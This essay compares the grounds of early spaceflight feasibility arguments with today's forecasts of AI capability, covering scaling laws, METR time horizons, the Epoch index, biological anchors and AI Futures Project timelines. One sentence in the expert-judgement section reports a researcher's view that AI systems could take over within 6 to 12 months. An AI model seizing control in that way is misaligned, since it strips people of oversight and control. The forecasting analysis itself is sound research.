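Six conditions help separate the claims that held up from those that did not. The table shows how well each of the three papers meets them.

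| Condition | Tsiolkovsky, 1903 | Oberth, 1923 | Clarke, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws already tested in the relevant range | Yes, for motion | Yes for motion, no for cooling and re-entry | Yes for orbits, not yet for radio through the ionosphere |
| A target stated as a number | Orbital and escape velocity | The same, but no clear number for profit | Orbital velocity, the 24-hour orbit and a field strength |
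| A short formula linking the parts to the target | The rocket equation | The rocket equation | One formula each for orbit, radio power and rocket |
| A margin for error | None in the exhaust velocity | Yes, in the exhaust velocity | Large for solar power, none for the climb to the relay's orbit |
| Measured properties of real materials and fuels | Heat of the fuel, but no tank weights | Known metals, but no tested engine | Exhaust of existing rockets, raised for expected improvements |
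| Independent people reaching the same result | Yes, for the equation | Yes, for the equation | Yes, for the orbit |

Astronomers had already tested Newton's laws at the speeds spaceflight requires. The planets circle the Sun at 5 to 48 km/s, and by 1903 astronomers had been using those laws to predict their positions for two centuries. A satellite moving at 7.9 km/s therefore needed no new physics. Clarke had no such evidence that radio waves would pass through the ionosphere, but he admitted this and proposed tests.

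Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, applies this condition strictly. He excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting because they would need scientific theories nobody has demonstrated. By the same standard, Oberth's plan for bringing passengers home was not exploratory engineering, since he had no tested account of re-entry heating.

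Phoenix argues that scientists who can't find a specific error in a design should say they don't know whether it will work. That is reasonable, but a design can also fail because of something its author left out. For example, a critic could have checked every figure Oberth gave for Model B without finding a problem with heat.

With a numerical target, people can show that a design fails. Anyone with the rocket equation can calculate that a V-2 falls far short of the 7.9 km/s needed for orbit. Nobody could use a similar calculation to check Oberth's claim that spaceflight might become profitable under certain economic conditions, or Clarke's claim that his relays would cost only a fraction as much as ground networks.

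The rocket equation is valuable because it is short and leaves little to get wrong. A designer who knows nothing about pumps can still use it, because a pump affects the final speed only through the exhaust velocity and the mass ratio. When Tsiolkovsky estimated the speed of a rocket train with a rough rule instead of his equation, his answer was about a quarter too high.

Long arguments are more likely to fail than short ones. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in his foreword to Drexler's book, compares looking far ahead to building a tall, slender tower, and recommends supporting each important step in several ways before starting the next. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. If each step has two independent supports, each 90% reliable, and needs only one of them, the chance rises to about 90%.

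The exhaust velocity Tsiolkovsky assumed left no margin for error. With a real hydrogen engine and a propellant ratio of 3, his rocket would have reached only 6.1 km/s of the 9.4 km/s it needed. Another hydrogen stage underneath could supply the missing 3.3 km/s. If that stage's tanks and engines weighed a tenth as much as its propellant, the whole rocket would be only about 2.4 times heavier. Tsiolkovsky was right about feasibility partly because adding a stage, which he had not yet considered, could make up for his optimism about exhaust velocity.

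Clarke assumed an exhaust velocity of 3.3 km/s, which was below the 5.2 km/s he gave as the theoretical figure for hydrogen and oxygen but well above what the rockets of 1945 achieved. He also mentioned a way to make up for slower engines. This was "cellular construction", a British Interplanetary Society idea for building a rocket out of many small units and dropping each one as it burned out. He thought this could give a mass ratio of up to 1,000. At that ratio, a rocket with an exhaust velocity of only 2 km/s would reach 13.8 km/s, slightly more than the trip to his relay's orbit requires. Nobody had built a rocket like that either, so the idea added an option to his case but didn't settle it.

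The measured inputs are the weakest part of Drexler's example. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, he writes that early twentieth-century engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably well, and so were confident about multistage rockets. But Tsiolkovsky made no such estimate in 1903. His paper has one stage and no tank weights, although a review of *Radical Abundance* on Fourmilab credits his 1903 work with showing that a multistage rocket could reach orbit and that known materials would be good enough. Oberth is a better model for exploratory engineering, because he specified the metals, pressures, stages and weights of his rockets.

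Comparing independent derivations of the rocket equation can catch mistakes in the mathematics, but not errors in the laws of motion they all started from. Goddard's measurements of exhaust velocity were a stronger check because they could have contradicted the theory. People who agreed on the equation still disagreed about what was practical. Robert Esnault-Pelterie used the same formula as Tsiolkovsky but had much less faith in chemical fuels.

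Tested laws and measured inputs matter most. A designer can often restore a lost margin by adding a stage or using a bigger mirror, but more calculation can't make up for a missing law or measurement.

### The ether and the atomic rocket

In his 1903 paper, Tsiolkovsky also argued that almost unlimited chemical energy was possible. He noticed that reactions between light elements usually release more heat per kilogram than reactions between heavy ones. The table gives his heat figures, with the last column converting them to the heat released for a fixed number of molecules.

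| Product | Relative weight of one molecule or formula unit | Heat per kilogram | Heat per mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 18 | 3,825 kcal | 69 kcal |
| Carbon dioxide | 44 | 2,204 kcal | 97 kcal |
| Silica | 60 | 3,654 kcal | 219 kcal |
| Sulphur dioxide | 64 | 1,250 kcal | 80 kcal |
| Copper oxide | 80 | 546 kcal | 43 kcal |

The pattern is partly real. Apart from silica, the heat per mole varies by only a little more than a factor of two, so a kilogram of lighter molecules tends to release more heat because it contains more of them. Silica doesn't fit, because silicon is more than twice as heavy as carbon but its oxide releases 66% more heat per kilogram than carbon's. Tsiolkovsky acknowledged many exceptions but still proposed drawing a smooth curve through the points.

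He then extended the pattern beyond hydrogen, the lightest element known. If chemists ever split the elements into something lighter, he reasoned, the new substances would release incomparably more energy when they combined. He also applied the pattern to the ether, the medium physicists then believed carried light. He thought its atoms must have almost no weight and would therefore have infinite energy when they combined.

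This argument meets none of the six conditions. He had no tested law for elements lighter than hydrogen and no measurements of any fuel made from them. His curve was a loose pattern, and the infinite energy he got from it can't be compared with a target or given a margin. Even the real part of the pattern doesn't support his conclusion, because dividing by a tiny weight gives a huge energy only if the heat per molecule stays about the same, and he had no reason to expect that. Physicists later abandoned the ether, and chemists never found an element lighter than hydrogen.

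A few lines later he returned to 5,700 m/s as the most that anyone could count on for the time being. No chemical rocket has exceeded that exhaust speed. One of the fastest was tested on the ground in the 1960s, when American engineers reached about 5,300 m/s with a combination of lithium, fluorine and hydrogen.

Clarke's forecast of atomic rockets is a more instructive failure because it relied on a real source of energy. He doubted that they would take as long as twenty years to arrive, and he expected them to reach even the more distant planets with propellant making up only a few per cent of their mass.

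He was right that the rocket equation would still apply. At the 3,000 km/s exhaust velocity he expected, a ship carrying propellant equal to 3% of its other mass would gain 89 km/s. At the 8 km/s that engineers later reached, the same ship would gain 0.24 km/s, about the speed of an airliner.

But he had no design for the engine. To expel hydrogen at 3,000 km/s by heating it, an engine would have to bring the gas to a few hundred million degrees. Tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, about 3,400 °C. Drexler's rule against assuming materials stronger than those known would have excluded a solid engine at that temperature. Tsiolkovsky had also started from the energy in a fuel, but he could explain how an engine would turn it into motion.

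Clarke's forecast therefore had no formula linking the parts of an engine to its exhaust velocity, no measured properties of materials that could survive in the engine, and no margin for error. Esnault-Pelterie had independently looked to radium for energy more than thirty years earlier, but this added little support. Both men saw how much energy atoms contain, but neither could say how to get it into the exhaust.

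These papers are famous because spaceflight succeeded, so they cannot show how often calculations of this kind fail. Comparing claims by the same author partly addresses this problem, because the claims about the ether and the atomic rocket were preserved alongside the successful calculations, whether or not they were right. Each author had the same talent and enthusiasm for spaceflight in both cases, so neither can explain why one claim succeeded and another failed. But the comparison does not show how many forgotten designs met all six conditions and still did not work. It also involves only a handful of claims, and conditions are easier to fit to results that are already known.

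A fairer test would apply the method to a machine before anyone knows whether it works. Drexler did that in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular machines, but the result is still open. Drexler quotes a 2006 conclusion by a committee of the American National Research Council that the performance of such machines could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Rintamaki, in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024), judged that the mathematics worked well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not for machines as fast or strong as Drexler suggests. Rintamaki found only a handful of relevant published experiments. In one of them, a Japanese group in 2003 used the tip of a microscope to pick up single silicon atoms and put them down again.

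### Possible is not the same as soon

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physical law allows the factories Drexler describes. But he warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance", because a physical limit is little guide to how fast anyone will approach it. He points out that Drexler's conclusions would still be correct if technology kept improving at its current rate for a few centuries, or if it slowed to a tenth of that rate and took millennia.

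Hanson guessed in 2013 that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way to Drexler's factories in 27 years, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his figures give about 60 to 240 years. Either way, he had to estimate how quickly people were making progress, which nobody can derive from the strength of a chemical bond or from the rocket equation.

Drexler concedes that his method cannot predict dates or development costs. In a passage Hanson quotes, he describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the consequences of human actions. His remarks about timing have been less consistent than his physics. In 2006 he wrote that abilities of this kind might arrive sooner than most people expect, but in a 2013 opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School he wrote that revolutionary results "will not come quickly". Hanson complains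 that Drexler also writes about sudden change, and that his only argument for it is the speed of the finished factories.

We can calculate part of a product's cost from physics. According to Goodreads, Drexler estimated that his factories could make products for about twenty cents a kilogram, but he was adding up raw materials and energy. The equivalent for a rocket is propellant, which accounts for well under 1% of what a customer pays for a typical launch. Most of the money goes on building and preparing the rocket and recovering its development cost. Oberth greatly underestimated the price of reaching orbit even though he had the right equation.

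Szabo suggests supplementing the engineering with "exploratory business plans", which estimate costs and income for machines that nobody can build yet. He wrote one for mining gold on Mars, assuming that the planet has ores as rich as those of the prehistoric Earth. These plans test whether anyone could make money while developing a distant technology, or would face a "product desert", his term for a period with nothing to sell. Rocketry went through such a period between Oberth's book and the first commercial satellite, and armies funded it for most of that time.

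## What are forecasts of AI capability calculated from?

Robin Hanson objected to Drexler that predicting when a technology will arrive requires an estimate of how fast people are making progress, and this applies to AI as well. AI forecasters mostly measure past systems, fit a curve to the results and extend it. They measure how well a model predicts text, how long a task it can complete, or how it scores on tests. Some compare computers with the brain instead, and others rely on their own judgement.

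### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms, A/N^α and B/D^β, are the added loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of text. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

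The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models that took roughly the same computing power to train.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

According to the formula, DeepMind had made Gopher too big and trained it on too little text. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, scored 67.6% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%. But the formula gives only the loss, so somebody has to test a model with a loss of 1.94 to learn what it can do.

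Scaling laws have predicted loss well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The constants in the formula are less certain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the DeepMind data in 2024, they estimated E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The losses that the two versions of the formula predict for a model like Chinchilla differ by only 2%, but the amount of loss that more computing power could still remove falls from 0.25 to 0.16 in the refitted version.

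Developers now also spend computing power in two ways that the formula leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question, by writing out its reasoning or making many attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. In 50 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

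1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Making more attempts doesn't change the model's parameters or training text, so the 2022 formula gives the same loss for one attempt as for fifty. Forecasters who want to predict abilities now measure them directly instead.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that it is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. That length is the time a skilled person would need, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

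METR has each model attempt every task several times and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Its horizon was 17.4 hours at 50% success but only 3.1 hours at 80%, which makes k about 0.8. On a task twice as long as its horizon, the model would succeed about 36% of the time.

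To forecast, one assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. With a starting horizon H₀ and a doubling time d, the horizon after a time t is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days), and every 89 days since 2024. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The table shows the horizon that each rate implies a year later.

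| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 161 days | 4.8 times | 26 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 107 days | 10.6 times | 57 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 92 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 with results on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A working week is close to the 37 hours that the trend since 2023 implied. The match is rough because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone ran from 2.8 to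 12.2 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

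A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

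METR chose tasks that a computer can score, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried some tasks that require judgement for its November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any job for a week.

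### Too fast and too slow

In METR's first published trend, from March 2025, the length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled about every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows that models released later that year reached the predicted lengths one to three months early, so the trend was too slow.

Others expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled thinking there were reasonably good arguments that much more reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2.3 hours, or 3.6 on METR's later set of tasks. A model passed 8 hours the following February, about half a year later than the arguments had suggested.

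That same month, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in a preprint that the exponential trend was an S-shaped curve about to level off. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) reports that on the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had already explained that it doesn't fit S-shaped curves because the first half of one looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop. This is a good reason to distrust a predicted ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

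Cotra (2026) reviewed her January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She had expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative. A horizon of one working week by November is at the upper end of her range.

A forecast for models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning was less accurate. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that the time horizon of such models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by 2030. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, about what they had predicted for 2030.

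### The Epoch index

A single test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through other models that took both. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

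In September 2026 Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that trend from GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives a score of about 168 in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, about five months ahead of the trend. One or two high scores aren't enough to tell whether the trend has changed, but it has changed before. Epoch had earlier estimated that progress nearly doubled in speed during 2024, from about 8 points a year, so a forecaster who extended the 2023 trend would have predicted far too little progress.

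Nobody knows what a model with 200 points could do, because the points don't correspond to any particular work. Some forecasters therefore convert index scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is expected, since METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR warns that most real work is not. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than in the extrapolations, which casts more doubt on the trend than the gap does.

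### Comparisons with the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI and when somebody could afford it, without measuring any AI's abilities. It based the computing estimates on biology, so people call the method "biological anchors".

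One anchor is a human childhood and youth. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined the size of the brain with the amount of data that artificial networks need. She then projected spending, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms to find the year when the required computing would become affordable.

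The result depends heavily on the anchor. If the affordable amount of computation grew tenfold every two years, it would take 34 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest. Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

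Developers have already passed the lowest anchor, the number of operations in a human upbringing. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times that number, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. This is only slight evidence against Cotra's forecast, which gave that anchor a weight of 5%. It is stronger evidence against the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second, and that a $10 million supercomputer would provide this before 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2002, years before anyone knew how to make them hold a conversation.

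### Models built on top of trends

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts measured trends into a larger model in which AI also speeds up AI research. One of the model's milestones is the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

A simplified version of the calculation needs three numbers. If the horizon is now H, an automated coder needs a horizon of R, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

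d × log₂(R/H)

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained why they had changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo had cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new figures and the latest models. He had also cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Starting from that model's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and counting a year of work as about 2,000 hours, the old numbers give a wait of 68 months and the new ones 43. Most of the difference comes from the doubling time, because cutting the required horizon to a third saves only 1.6 doublings.

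Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than the simple formula gives because the full model allows the doublings to speed up.

The required horizon is the weakest input. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, but their forecast dates hardly changed. If programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, the method extrapolates the growth of u − 1, which is zero when AI gives no help.

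The forecast dates changed a great deal in November. On the 5th, after studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives its main figures. Since October 2025, the models' combined test score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. One plus 80% of 0.9 is about 1.7, so on these figures AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

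Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their model had not predicted this. In August even Kokotajlo's version, which forecast the fastest progress, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as an AI that a company would choose for research over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

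To get a new date from the old model, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures had a speed-up that large by November. The group could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

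The METR figures are hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that progress at Anthropic has accelerated but thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. He also points out that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon surpass experts in every other field, where data may be much harder to collect.

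The group's best-known forecast, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, was first too fast and later too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%. In November they calculated that, if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

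### Expert judgement

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said on 25 November 2026 that "Minimal AGI" had a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and gave 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg. By "Minimal AGI" he means AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. He gave a similar estimate at the end of 2011, when he wrote that his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

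Such estimates can combine evidence that no formula covers, but outsiders can't check how an expert arrived at a number. They also have a poor record, having predicted both too much progress and too little. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%.

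The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of dated predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight, and he has promised to score them every year until 2050. Many give a year before which something will not happen, and others give a year by which it will. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018.

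He predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would build on a paper already in print. Language models fit both parts, but he did not know they would be the big thing, and he calls the date lucky. He scores his own predictions, and a prediction that something will not happen before a certain year is safer when that year is earlier. His successes are also better evidence of how slowly companies deploy machines than of what AI can do in a laboratory. He thinks people often confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment, but deployment surprised him too. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had flown 46 times when he made his predictions, and eight years later it had flown 582 times.

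## Do AI forecasts rest on the same kind of grounds?

AI forecasters have weaker grounds for their dates than Tsiolkovsky, Oberth and Clarke had for claiming that spaceflight was possible. This is partly because dates are harder to work out, and the three men could not calculate them either. AI forecasters also lack a tested law for working out what a new machine will be able to do. The claim that human-level AI is possible has much better support than the forecasts of when it will arrive.

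The table applies the six conditions to the forecasting methods that involve a calculation. It leaves out forecasts in which an expert gives only a probability, because there is nothing in them to check.

| Condition | Scaling laws | Task-length trends | Comparisons with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws already tested in the relevant range | A fitted formula with a partial theory | A fitted line with no theory | No law linking computing to intelligence |
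| A target stated as a number | A loss, but nobody knows which loss gives which ability | A task length, but forecasters disagree about which | A number of operations, anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ |
| A short formula linking the parts to the target | Yes, for loss | Only from the date to the task length | Only for when the computing becomes affordable |
| A margin for error | Small | Possible, by allowing for slower growth | Wide for the target, too narrow for algorithms |
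| Measured properties of real systems | Yes, but companies keep many of them secret | Yes, but with few human timings of the longest tasks | Rough estimates |
| Independent people reaching the same result | On the shape of the curve, but not at first on how to use it | Partly, since Epoch's index also sped up in 2024 | On dates, which forecasters later abandoned |

### Is a scaling law a law?

Hoffmann's team fitted their formula to data rather than deriving it from how a network learns. Tsiolkovsky could apply Newton's laws to a machine nobody had built, but developers with a new kind of model have to train small versions of it before they can get any numbers from the formula.

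A formula can be useful without a theory behind it. Oberth relied on the measured strength of copper without knowing why copper was that strong. Similarly, the loss of language models has fallen along a smooth curve as computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, and developers have used such curves to decide how large to make their models. But a forecaster has to extend the curve past the largest model anyone has trained, while Oberth used copper within the range where people had tested it.

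Researchers also have to measure carefully to find the curve at all. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with many combinations of settings. With 4 combinations at each size they saw no scaling law, with 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. So a researcher who finds no law may not have tuned the models well enough.

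Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have started to supply a theory. They begin with the fact that words far apart in a text are less strongly related than words close together. The strength of the relation falls with the distance n roughly as n^(−β). A model can learn a relation only if it stands out from chance, and in a training text of P tokens, chance variation is about 1/√P. Setting the two equal gives the longest distance the model can make use of:

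n = P^(1/(2β))

The next token also becomes easier to predict when more of the preceding text is available. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls roughly as n^(−γ). Putting in the distance from the first formula gives

removable loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The measured values for a collection of short stories were 0.325 for γ and 0.88 for β, which give an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the text should therefore cut the removable loss by about 12%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted cut is about 9%. Models trained on each collection followed the predictions closely.

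This is much more like Tsiolkovsky's method, because the exponent comes from properties of the text and not from fitting the curve it predicts. But it is less independent than his heat of combustion, since the researchers had to train language models to measure γ. They tested the theory on relations spanning a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. The theory also covers only the effect of more text, not of larger models. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Debowski, 2025) connects scaling laws to the distribution of common and rare words in a language, but leaves the values of the exponents to a fuller theory.

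### From loss to abilities

Even with a complete theory of loss, a forecaster would not know what a model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). On 18 of them, models improved smoothly and predictably as their loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

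Loss still helps predict what a model can do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their sizes and designs differ. A developer who has tested one model can therefore estimate what another with the same data and loss will do. This doesn't work for losses lower than any model has reached, because a new ability might appear suddenly at one of them.

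Some researchers predict test scores from computing power instead of from loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions to estimate, for each amount of computing, a score that only a few models should exceed. They fitted their curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six tests, the share of later models below the curve was within 2% of what they expected. In mathematics, the best score for a given amount of computing kept rising, presumably because developers found better ways to train models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past ones and from its loss on individual tokens. These methods can work well for a test that already exists, but they need scores to learn from, so they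 can't predict an ability that nobody has measured.

### What number would count?

A rocket has to reach about 7.9 km/s to orbit the Earth, but there is no agreed number for general intelligence. Forecasters use different milestones, such as transformative AI, the automated coder and "Minimal AGI". *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to Cotra's report on the grounds that the hard part is estimating how much computing general intelligence requires. According to this critique, Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced her biological estimates of that amount with his own.

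Forecasters can reply that narrower targets do have numbers, and that the exact number may not matter much. Suppose they disagree about whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of one month of work (about 167 hours) or three years (6,000 hours). The longer horizon is 36 times the shorter one, or 5.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the disagreement changes the forecast date by only about 21 months.

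A satellite stays in orbit at 7.9 km/s because the Earth curves away beneath it as fast as gravity pulls it down. No comparable law implies that a company can do without its programmers once AI can complete tasks that take a person a year, and the AI Futures Project has acknowledged that perhaps no finite task length would be enough.

The share of research work that AI can do is a more promising target, because simple arithmetic connects it to the speed of research. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of at most

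1 / (1 − s)

Automating half the work can at most double the speed of research, and automating 90% can make it at most ten times as fast. For AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.7, as METR's figures for Anthropic suggest, it would have to take over at least 41% of the work, measured by the time people spent on it. An AI that writes 90% of a company's code may therefore speed up research very little if the staff used to spend most of their time planning experiments and waiting for results. The formula is sound, but forecasters have no way to calculate this share for a model that nobody has trained.

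### Secret inputs and shared guesses

Any well-equipped laboratory in 1903 could measure the heat of burning hydrogen, but companies hold many of the numbers AI forecasters need and don't publish them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines 62 AI systems and finds only seven with both an estimate of the computing used to train them and a time horizon from METR. Of the 27 systems with private parameters, 19 have no computing estimate. None of the 35 systems with downloadable parameters has a METR horizon.

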